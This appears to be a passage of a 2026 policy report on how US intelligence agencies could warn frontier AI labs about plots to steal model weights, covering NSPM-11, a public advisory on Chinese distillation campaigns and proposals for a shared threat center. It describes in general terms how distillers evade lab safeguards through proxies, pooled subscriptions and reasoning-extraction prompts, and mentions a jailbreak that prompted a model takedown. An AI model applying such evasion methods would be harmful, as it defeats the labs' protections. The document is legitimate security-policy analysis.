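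The administration made several announcements about AI companies around the deadline. On September 29 Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments on matters such as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Better internal controls would make it harder for an employee to steal model weights, no matter who they were working for. But the commitments concern the companies' own conduct, and a lab can keep all of them without receiving any information from an intelligence agency.

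Two days later, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called for deeper collaboration with industry to counter China and warned against overregulating AI (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

On October 4, the day after the deadline, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the personnel office. They report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

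The Force could become the body that section 4(c) lacks. Clayton is responsible by law for protecting intelligence sources, so he is unusually well placed to get a report released to a lab, and he has direct access to the president. But Trump has not said what powers the Force will have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). None of the four leaders comes from NSA or the FBI. CISA, the civilian agency that shares threat information with companies, has no visible role, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). The Force is also supposed to handle relations with consumers, infrastructure companies, public interest groups and religious organizations, which may leave little time for maintenance contractors.

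### Software flaws and model testing

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It led to two more channels between labs and the government, both of which mainly carry information out of the labs.

In July the White House said it would form a group of AI developers and providers of essential services to share software vulnerabilities that advanced models find and coordinate the response, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). If a lab's model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, the group can help get it fixed before criminals find it. Labs also benefit when others report flaws in the ordinary software they run. But anyone might exploit a flaw, so Lab A can't learn from a flaw report whether Country X plans to attack it,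 or when.

The other channel is for testing models before release. The order gave the secretaries of the treasury, war and homeland security 60 days, until August 1, to address the secure deployment of frontier models, with the secretary of war acting through NSA's director. The result was a classified framework. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that companies can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and that NSA's director decides which models the framework covers. The government does not require a license. NSA's deputy director wants access to every model but did not say which companies were taking part.

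The framework doesn't require NSA to share threat intelligence with companies in return, but it could make sharing easier. If companies have read the classified framework, rather than an unclassified summary from NSA, someone at each company must have a clearance. A person cleared to discuss testing is much closer to being able to receive a classified warning. NSA also learns from testing which models would be most dangerous if stolen, so it can work out which labs a foreign intelligence service will want to steal from first.

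The timing doesn't help much, though. If Lab A planned to give its new model to trusted partners in mid-May, NSA might first see it in mid-April, about six weeks after the source reported that Country X had already recruited the technician. If NSA holds its own copy of the weights for testing, spies would also have a second place to steal them from. It is unclear from the public accounts whether "access" means a copy or only the ability to send the model questions.

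Labs also have a civilian channel. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models for the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering pre-release testing and AI security research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI probably knows more people at the labs than any other agency, but it doesn't collect intelligence, so it would depend on agencies that do for warnings about spies.

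### What Congress has done

Congress had already given NSA a related task in Public Law 119-60, the annual defense act that Trump signed in December 2025. The law requires the agency to produce guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign actors. It also directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements, including for insider threats, for the companies that build or host AI for it.

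Guidance is useful, and unlike a classified report it can go to the site manager and the cooling firm. But it has to apply to every developer, so it is closer to Lab A's tear line than to the two reports above it. The Pentagon's requirements could make the weights safer by forcing contractors to spend more on guarding them, but they would put no new duties on the agencies that might know who is trying to break in.

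Congress could change that in the intelligence bills for fiscal 2027. One clause could require agencies to warn labs about specific plots unless a senior official decides that the risk to a source is too great. Another could require an agency to sponsor clearances for a few people at each lab. Neither the House nor the Senate bill appears to have become law. Last year's intelligence act passed as part of the defense act, and this year's may pass that way too.

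### When a lab and the government fall out

Section 4(c) assumes that both sides want to cooperate. That is doubtful in Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after it insisted on limits to military use of its models.

The courts have split on the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

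The government argues that soldiers can't depend on a tool that its maker might restrict or alter during a war, and that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military acts within the law. Trump wrote this position into NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that the armed forces need. The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

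Anthropic argues that a company may decline to sell its product for uses it considers dangerous, and that the government punished Anthropic for saying so in public. The Pentagon was free to buy from another company, but calling an American company a threat to the supply chain goes much further than ending a contract.

Whoever is right, the dispute has little to do with whether the government should warn Anthropic about attempts to steal its models. If Country X stole Claude's weights, it would get the same abilities whether or not the Pentagon was a customer. The government could reply that it should share secrets only with companies it trusts, but its distrust is about whether Anthropic would interfere with a model on a military network. It doesn't follow that Anthropic's security chief would leak a report about a plot to steal the company's most valuable property. The chief has every reason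 to keep such a report quiet.

Trump's memorandum partly reflects this. Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may set up a process for granting waivers of up to a year where national security requires them, and "threat intelligence sharing" is a listed ground. The agency head must personally report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

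The waiver is useful, but a company in Anthropic's position couldn't count on it. Agencies don't have to create a waiver process. The phrase could also refer to intelligence that goes from the company to the government. Anthropic's team finds hackers misusing Claude, and the government might want a waiver to keep receiving those reports without sharing anything in return. A waiver also only prevents a contract from being terminated under the memorandum. It wouldn't lift the supply-chain designation, which rests on separate laws.

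NSA's place in the Pentagon makes sharing intelligence harder still, because the center that is supposed to help labs belongs to the department that Anthropic is fighting in court. The Next Web names Hegseth among the officials responsible for the partnerships. An NSA analyst who wanted to warn Anthropic might need approval from superiors who have spent most of the year arguing that the company is a danger.

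The government might also find it useful to withhold warnings to put pressure on labs. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, treats contracts paired with threat intelligence as incentives for companies to cooperate. That may work well with a lab that is undecided about defense work. But if warnings are part of the reward for a contract, a lab that refuses the contract loses them, and its weights become easier to steal. The country would bear much of the loss from a theft. Seeing this, other labs might accept terms they think unwise to avoid being cut off.

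Relations between Anthropic and the administration have not broken down completely, since the company signed the White House accord four days after losing in the appeals court. Anthropic could also get a warning without going through the Pentagon. The energy secretary and the director of national intelligence could each develop a partnership with it under section 4(c), and the FBI doesn't need a contract, a partnership or a waiver to tell a company that someone is trying to steal from it. But if the person the FBI agent calls has no security clearance, the agent could pass on only what the agency that owns the secret had agreed to declassify.

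## The public advisory on Chinese distillation of American models

An agency doesn't need to clear anyone if it can write its warning for the public. The most detailed example that concerns AI labs is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which NSA, CISA and the FBI published on September 8. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models. The advisory is marked TLP:CLEAR, so readers may share it with anyone. The invented Lab A's site manager, foreign engineers and cooling firm could all read it.

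### How distillation differs from stealing weights

Suppose a Chinese company wants its model to get better at fixing software. It sends a million programming problems to Claude through ordinary accounts and saves the answers. It then trains its own model on them, adjusting its weights until its answers resemble Claude's. Labs do the same with their own models, because it is a cheap way to make a small model that performs reasonably well.

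A company that distills Claude ends up with a different set of weights from Claude's, and it still needs chips and a decent model to start from. The copy is usually worse than the original. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, conceded in an April memo that distilled models don't fully match the American ones, according to The Signal's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026). A thief who takes the weights, by contrast, gets the whole model, perhaps before the lab has released it.

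Distillation is also much easier for a lab to see than the copying of its weights, because every request arrives at the lab's own servers. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). That is about 19 a second. It is harder to recognize that thousands of separate accounts belong to one customer. Still, a lab probably needs the government's help more against spies trying to copy its weights than against distillers.

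### What the agencies disclosed

The agencies say the six companies extracted "billions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word) over millions of requests. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the details for Z.AI.

| Company | American models it allegedly used | When | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Reasoning, legal work and writing, for R1 and V3 |
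| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, including Claude Fable 5 | Since mid-2025 | Software engineering and math, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Late 2025 | Reasoning and software engineering, for M2 |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 versions | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding and agentic work, for Step 4 |
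| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | By mid-2026 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies describe the access routes in general terms. Some requests go straight to a lab's programming interface, and others go through cloud companies or through aggregators, which resell access to many models and hide who is sending the requests. The companies also use "transfer stations", gray-market proxies that get around the labs' ban on customers in China. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. If a lab blocks one route, software switches the requests to another.

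SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that DeepSeek prompted models to narrate their reasoning step by step, which labs try to prevent because it teaches a rival model the method as well as the answer. It also reports that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The agencies recommend three actions:

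- Labs should look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately hit their maximum usage.
- They should subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful.
- They should share intelligence with each other, cloud companies and aggregators, since each sees only part of a campaign.

Altering answers is the most contentious of these. The agencies want labs to do it without telling the customer, because a distiller who knew would switch accounts. SecureWorld points out that honest customers who use a model heavily may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers too. Publishing the advice also weakens it, though perhaps not by much, since the agencies report that the distilling companies already test answers for such countermeasures.

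Outsiders can check the advisory because it is public, and parts of it are sloppy. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until the end of September 2025. Their 18 entries for Moonshot count one model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and by its nickname, Nano Banana. They also include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a license that lets people build on it. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but a lab's security chief should probably not treat every line as carefully checked intelligence.

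### What the agencies withheld

The agencies don't explain how they know any of this. They could have learned it from the labs' logs, intercepted messages, an informant at one of the companies, or all of these. The only source they cite for DeepSeek's conduct is the company's technical report, which they use to dispute its claim that training V3 cost $5.6 million.

Any classified intelligence behind the advisory may be unremarkable. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents. These revealed increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. If reporters could learn that much from public documents, the agencies could have written a good part of the advisory from the same material and the labs' records.

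The claim that the Chinese government was "likely" aware is harder to infer from such material. In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. Awareness is a much weaker charge, since a government could learn a lot just by reading its own country's technical papers. The difference matters to a lab because a state directing the effort might bribe a technician, which a company that only wants cheap training data is unlikely to do.

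SecureWorld's account of the advisory mentions no list of accounts or internet addresses. A lab therefore learns how distillers behave but still has to find them itself.

### How much was new to the labs

The advisory's main accusation wasn't new to American AI developers. Mahmood, a policy researcher, told a House committee in written testimony in April 2026 that DeepSeek's R1 had attracted a highly publicized accusation of distillation in early 2025, and that all the major American AI companies had by then accused Chinese firms of it. On February 23, Anthropic had reported more than 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through about 24,000 accounts it called fraudulent. It also reported MiniMax's 24-hour switch then, so one of the advisory's most striking details had been public for more than six months when the advisory came out.

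On July 22, Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 but presented no evidence that the results went into Kimi K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). The agencies repeated the accusation seven weeks later.

The agencies mostly added breadth, by naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, which were not among the three firms in Anthropic's February disclosure. OpenAI can see what StepFun asks GPT but not what it asks Claude, and the advisory covers both. That could help OpenAI understand why a suspicious customer disappeared after being blocked. But to catch the customer when it moves to another developer's model, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to compare accounts. SecureWorld observes that the agencies don't name anyone to organize this or set out what legal protection the companies would need.

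The warning's delay varied by company. The agencies published the advisory at least 20 months after DeepSeek's campaign began, when R1 had been out for more than a year and a half. The delay was about eight weeks from release for Kimi K3, and perhaps two or three months for Z.AI's latest activity. Even the shorter delays are too long for a warning to stop a particular campaign, since Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

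But officials may have given the labs names and accounts months before the public warning in September. The Next Web reported in April that Kratsios's memo committed the government to providing American AI companies with intelligence about distillation. The administration also planned to work with the companies to identify the campaigns and build defenses, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). The labs very likely gave the government information too, because the lists of which Claude and GPT versions each Chinese company used look like something they could have supplied.

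The advisory may have helped small AI developers, cloud resellers and aggregators more than the four big labs. Those groups rarely have a contact at NSA, and distillers use some of them to hide. A public document reaches all of them at once. It also reaches Beijing, and Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026) noted that Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping later that month. If officials chose the advisory's release date partly for diplomatic reasons, it is a poor guide to how fast they can warn a company.

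It is unclear whether the advisory reduced distillation. In October Anthropic said its safeguards were reducing the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent, and blocking harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. These figures are early and self-reported, and no public evidence connects them to the agencies' advice.

### Replies from China

Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Mao said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

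China's commerce ministry gave a fuller answer. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 10 the foreign ministry had not rebutted the specific allegations, and none of the companies was publicly known to have done so.

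A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, had answered the July accusation by joking that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on July 1 and Kimi K3 came out on July 15 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 on June 9, so the gap was five weeks. That is still probably too short to train a model of 2.8 trillion weights from scratch. But developers can add distilled examples in the last stage of training, which is much shorter, so the dates don't rule out distillation.

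The experts Shen quotes also objected to the word "theft", because nobody owns a copyright in a model's output. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that the American labs are themselves defending lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers over their training data.

The objection to "theft" seems right, at least for a customer who pays for answers and then trains on them, since that is a breach of contract. The ministry's point that everybody distills is weaker, because the agencies accept that the technique is legitimate and object instead to false accounts, hidden locations and broken terms of use. An American firm that distills a Chinese model whose license allows it has done none of these things.

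### Which warnings an agency can publish

Lab A's tear line named no country, company or target, but the September advisory named all three, which shows that an unclassified warning can be specific. The agencies could name them because the details don't point to any one source. Dozens of people at four American labs could have noticed Moonshot's requests, but only a few people in Country X knew about the technician.

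Agencies can also often publish a hacking group's methods, since its victims have seen them too. On August 26, NSA (2026) joined the FBI and a military cyber unit in a public warning about QTFY, a China-linked group that targets the military and critical infrastructure. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five AI-driven hacking tools that intruders have used in the United States. CISA describes the victims only by type, such as state governments, which is enough for defenders to know what to fix.

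When a break-in is still going on, warning the victim privately is usually better than announcing it publicly. If NSA announced that hackers were inside Lab A's network, the hackers would hide or move faster, and others might try the same route. A public warning makes more sense when there are too many victims to contact individually. In December 2020, CISA publicly ordered federal agencies to disconnect SolarWinds' software while Russian hackers were still exploiting it, because thousands of organizations had installed the infected update.

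Acting on the name of a suspected insider is risky for a lab even in private, and agencies can't responsibly publish the name before the person is charged. Prosecutors can release it after an arrest, as they did in the OpenAI case, but OpenAI's staff had already found the recorder by then.

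## Proposals for a standing center shared by government and labs

NSPM-11 lets agencies privately give a lab the name of a suspected spy, but it doesn't set up an office to do so. Some researchers want a permanent center where intelligence officers and lab staff would exchange secrets. Others think an industry association could do much of the work more cheaply, and a few want the government to guard the most advanced labs roughly as it guards nuclear sites.

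### The AI Threat Fusion Center

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) gives the most detailed design for a standing center. Rebecca Hersman, now at the research institute GovAI, used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction for the Pentagon. Her argument starts from a dispute that began on June 12, 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to take down two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the trigger was one narrow jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman calls this a "pickup game", in which the two sides made up the rules as they went, without agreeing on the facts.

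Her center would have a small core of cleared experts, all US citizens, some of them on loan from the labs. She expects clearances for company staff to remain slow, so the center would admit other people through one-time "read-ons", each covering a single secret. For example, the security chief of the hypothetical Lab A could be told about the technician without getting access to anything else. Most people at the labs would see only tear lines.

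Hersman also wants "time-driven downgrading", in which a report's classification would drop on a set date. This would work well for the three internet addresses in Lab A's report, because they lose most of their sensitivity once Country X's hackers have used and abandoned them. But the person who attended the planning meeting could be in danger for decades, so a set date would work badly for information about them.

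The center would have its own classified computers so its staff could test models against secret data. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, findings about what their models can do, and evidence that foreigners are targeting them. They would not hand over proprietary information or logs that identify users. Legal protections would stop regulators and prosecutors from using the shared data to punish anyone. The center would neither enforce the law nor collect foreign intelligence.

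Hersman models the proposed center on the National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress wrote into law in 2004 because agencies had failed to combine what they knew before the September 11 attacks. Analysts from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies work there together. Police officers and firefighters also serve tours at the center and help write versions of its reports that colleagues in their home departments can use. An engineer on loan from a lab could similarly help write versions for AI developers.

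The counterterrorism center is a weaker precedent for another part of her plan, a governing body with seats for companies, because the police officers and firefighters advise the center but don't govern it. The center's privacy protections for Americans have also proved easy to loosen. In 2012 the attorney general let it keep databases about Americans with no known link to terrorism for up to five years; the earlier limit was 180 days.

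### If the priority were stolen weights

Hersman proposes that the center start with biological weapons and then cover chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. She argues that cyberattacks are common and companies already have channels for reporting them, but no such channels exist for biology. Intelligence about who wants these weapons is also among the most closely held. She cites a 2025 benchmark on which AI models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, but notes that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

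This priority is reasonable, but a center designed around it would need several changes before it could help Lab A protect its weights. The lab staff on loan would have to be people who investigate insiders and run data centers, not biologists. Comparing labs' network records with secret lists of addresses, as CRISP does for power companies, would be a better use of the classified computers than testing models.

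The wall between the center and law enforcement should protect labs from being punished for what they report, but let the center refer suspected spies to the FBI. A lab that has found its model giving a customer dangerous advice may not report it if the report could be used against the lab. But if Lab A's technician is working for Country X, the lab wants the FBI to investigate and perhaps arrest him. Hersman names NSA and the CIA as agencies the center would bring together, but not the FBI, which would also need to take part.

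Labs could discuss a biological threat together, since it concerns all of them. But if they discussed a plot against one lab, its competitors would learn from the details when its next model is due and which of its sites has a problem. Company members of the governing body could therefore set general rules, but they shouldn't see individual cases.

Hersman's limits protect users and trade secrets, but to spot a recruited technician, the center might also need the names of all 600 outside workers who can enter Lab A's data centers. Those people work for other firms and have no say in whether the lab shares their names. The center would need a separate rule on how long it may keep the list and what other checks it may run on the names.

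### Lighter options

The electricity center that manages CRISP is an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which companies in one industry warn each other about attacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an ISAC for AI in July 2025. CSET notes that a bipartisan group of senators had earlier suggested one might be appropriate.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a 2025 RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues, supports an AI ISAC only if the labs show that they want one. It warns that government has set up many sharing platforms that companies barely used. In a 2019 survey it cites, only 17 percent of IT practitioners whose organizations used threat intelligence named such groups as their main source of it. The cheapest version of an AI ISAC would be a special interest group for frontier labs inside the existing ISAC for information technology.

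CSET suggests using the Frontier Model Forum, an association that had six leading AI companies as members when CSET wrote. The Forum could pass information between them and act as a single point of contact for national security agencies. It has the advantage of already existing, but Hersman argues that existing bodies lack the legal powers, cleared staff and classified systems to handle secret intelligence. Labs that aren't members would also need another way to take part.

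Mitch and colleagues also describe a broader voluntary model, in which labs regulate themselves and the government helps with standards, intelligence, security tests and staff vetting. They illustrate the intelligence part with a phishing campaign, in which hackers send lab employees deceptive emails to steal their passwords. An intelligence agency writes a tear line and gives it to one lead agency, which sends it to the labs. Each lab searches its systems for traces of the campaign and reports back, even if it finds none. The lead agency removes the labs' names and passes the results to the intelligence agencies. Labs that found traces get more details.

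The arrangement limits how many people learn the secret, because the fuller information goes only to labs that have shown they need it. But it works only for threats that leave something a lab can search for, such as a hostile link in Lab A's email. A bribe paid to a technician leaves nothing in the company's logs.

One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too many technical indicators, which companies can often get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide what to spend. This is one interview, but the complaint matches those from banks and power companies. The researchers want to begin by asking labs what they need. Anthropic had already asked the government in March 2025 for faster clearances and regular collaboration between labs and intelligence agencies.

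### Choosing a lead agency

Hersman leaves open where her center would be based. In *After Mythos*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Covino choose the Office of the Director of National Intelligence because it already collects classified reports from every agency. The office would work with CAISI, which knows the labs better, and send warnings to companies at whatever classification level they could handle. NSA would offer labs and their data centers the services it already provides to military suppliers. Mitch and colleagues think NSA or CISA might be better suited to intelligence work than CAISI.

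Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants CISA to lead. Its August 2026 report calls for designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector that explicitly includes model weights (described in Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The group argues that an attack on a few widely used models could spread to banks, power companies and government services at once, and that CISA is used to problems that cross industries. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that the designation can bring free security services and tailored, real-time threat intelligence, and predicted a turf war over who would lead.

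Several agencies already do related work. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software flaws, according to IAPS, while CAISI tests models and NSA runs the AI Security Center. Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so Rosen and Covino's choice looks the most likely. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) think CISA's absence could hurt the Force's work with infrastructure companies. That matters less to Lab A than having a single phone number that someone answers at night.

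### Heavier options

Besides the voluntary model, Mitch and colleagues sketch three ways to make labs meet security standards:

- Congress could require every developer of high-risk models to meet them, with audits, government break-in tests and fines. The example fines start at $100,000 and exceed $10 million for the worst failures.
- Federal agencies could refuse to buy models from labs that fail to meet them.
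- The industry could run its own certification body, which would publish the names of members that break its rules.

The researchers rate the first scheme as the most secure and the most burdensome. They rate the voluntary model as the least secure but the least work for companies. These ratings are judgments based on case studies and interviews. None of the three schemes would by itself give a lab information about who was trying to steal from it, but each could make agencies more willing to share that information. For example, an agency might trust a lab with a source's secret if inspectors had recently checked how the lab keeps secrets.

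*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) goes much further, even though Jason Ross Arnold is a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy. He would leave low-risk models alone and require transparency and some secrecy for intermediate ones. Developers of the riskiest models would have to use government-audited data centers, and their staff would need clearances. A new classification system would make those models, and the methods of building them, state secrets.

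Arnold proposes this because he thinks commercial companies can't defend themselves against a determined state. He relies on an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy, which found that some attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyze a data center. According to Arnold, Gladstone also concluded that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to labs' secrets, including weights, though no public case has confirmed that. He adds that secure data centers take years to build while models improve in months. This is a good reason to start early, but it also means his plan wouldn't protect the next few models.

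His plan would also need a change in the law. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Weights that a company trains with its own money for its own customers don't qualify. Congress could create an exception, as it did for nuclear weapons designs, which are secret by law even if a private citizen thinks of them. The comparison is imperfect, however, because AI companies sell subscriptions to models that run on those weights.

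*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, in the online journal Just Security, November 30, 2026) similarly argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility and not as "a private business decision". If the government accepted that, an agency that kept quiet about a plot against a lab would be failing at its job. The government would also have a strong argument for telling the lab how to guard its buildings and whom to employ. The president could adopt the proposals faster than Congress could pass a law, but the next president could cancel them just as quickly.

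### How the designs compare

The speeds below are rough estimates, since nobody has built most of these channels.

| Design | Who may enter | How fast a warning moves | What a lab gives | What restrains the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Threat Fusion Center | A cleared core, and others for one secret at a time | Days, once the agency that owns the secret agrees | Signs of misuse or foreign targeting, and findings about its models | A legal wall, and company seats on the governing body |
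| AI ISAC or Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Minutes between labs, but probably nothing classified | Whatever members choose to share | Companies run it |
| RAND's voluntary model | A few cleared staff, with tear lines for the rest | Hours or days after the tear line is ready | The results of its own searches | A lab can stop taking part |
| Military-grade security | Everyone who works on the riskiest models | Hours, after months of vetting | Much of its control over staff, sites and publication | Whatever limits Congress writes |

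Most of the designs speed up the last step in delivering a warning. Lab A's report has to get from the agency that wrote it to the center before anyone can call the lab's security chief, and an ORCON marking would apply to the center's staff too. A standing center would help somewhat, because its officers would know whom to ask and would already have a secure room. A much larger improvement would require Congress or the director of national intelligence to set a deadline, such as 48 hours, for an agency to release a usable version or explain its refusal.

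Lab staff on loan to the center would also need permission to pass warnings to their employers, which reserve officers don't have. The agreement between the center and the labs could grant this permission by making the protection of model weights part of the staff's official duties.

### Antitrust and export controls

Frontier labs compete for the same customers and staff, so their lawyers worry when the labs pool information. The 2015 Act's protections probably don't cover sharing the name of a suspicious job applicant. A shared list of people not to hire could also look to lawyers like the agreements not to recruit each other's employees that led the Justice Department to sue Google, Apple and four other companies in 2010.

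Hersman points to a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information need not raise antitrust problems. She also proposes that companies send anonymized data to the center, which would combine it, so that competitors never exchange it directly. This works for information about attack methods but less well for insider threats, because a company deciding whom to hire needs to know a suspect's name. The center could check each lab's applicants itself and tell only that lab the result.

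Export controls are a bigger obstacle to Hersman's own priority. A lab that finds its model explaining how to make a nerve agent may break the law by sending the explanation to someone who isn't allowed to have it, even to report the danger. Penalties can be criminal, so keeping quiet is safer for the lab. Hersman thinks a formal center could settle who may receive such findings, though Congress might have to write new protections. A warning that a technician has met a foreign intelligence officer contains no weapons knowledge, so a center concerned with theft would face this problem much less often.

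### Leverage over the labs

Labs have recent reason to doubt that the government would use such a channel only to help them. The June order took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The Commerce Department lifted its controls on June 30, but the settlement covered only those models, and Just Security warns that any lab's next model could face the same treatment.

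Hersman's wall might not have prevented this. It would stop the Commerce Department from using a jailbreak that Anthropic reported to the center, but not one that officials heard about elsewhere. Once both the center and the department knew about the same flaw, Anthropic would have trouble proving where the department learned of it.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Emil Michael, a vice chair of the Force, will create a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They announced no matching deadline for agencies to warn the labs.

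The Force has until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI, so it could still add a duty to warn. The government has a good reason to want prompt reports, since a hacked lab can endanger people who have never used its models. But if a lab has to report every weakness and gets intelligence only when officials choose to share it, officials have two ways to put pressure on the lab.

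Officials could still withhold warnings even if access to the labs' data were restricted. To prevent this, Congress could open the center to any company that holds the weights of a model above a set level of capability, whether or not the company sells to the military. An agency could report any refusal to share a warning, in writing, to an inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees, which can both read the underlying intelligence. Company members of a governing body couldn't review these refusals because they couldn't tell whether an agency had withheld a warning to protect a source or to punish a lab.

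## Whether threat intelligence would make model weights safer

A channel between intelligence agencies and labs is worth building only if the warnings sent through it would prevent thefts. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* puts the usual case for one. AI companies can't hold off a state alone, so agencies should look for state efforts against them and quickly pass on what they find, in both classified and unclassified form. That case rests on four premises:

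1. Agencies know things about threats to labs that the labs and commercial security firms don't.
2. Agencies can pass that knowledge on in time.
3. The lab can act on it.
4. Acting makes theft materially less likely.

Each of the four premises is plausible, but a warning prevents a theft only if all four hold for the same plot, and they hold together much less often than any one of them does.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

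The value of a warning depends on how strong the attacker is and how good the lab's defenses already are. Most people who discuss this use terms from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attacks up to the matching category. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attacker definitions.

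| Category | Typical attacker | Rough size of the operation | Budget up to | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person for several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
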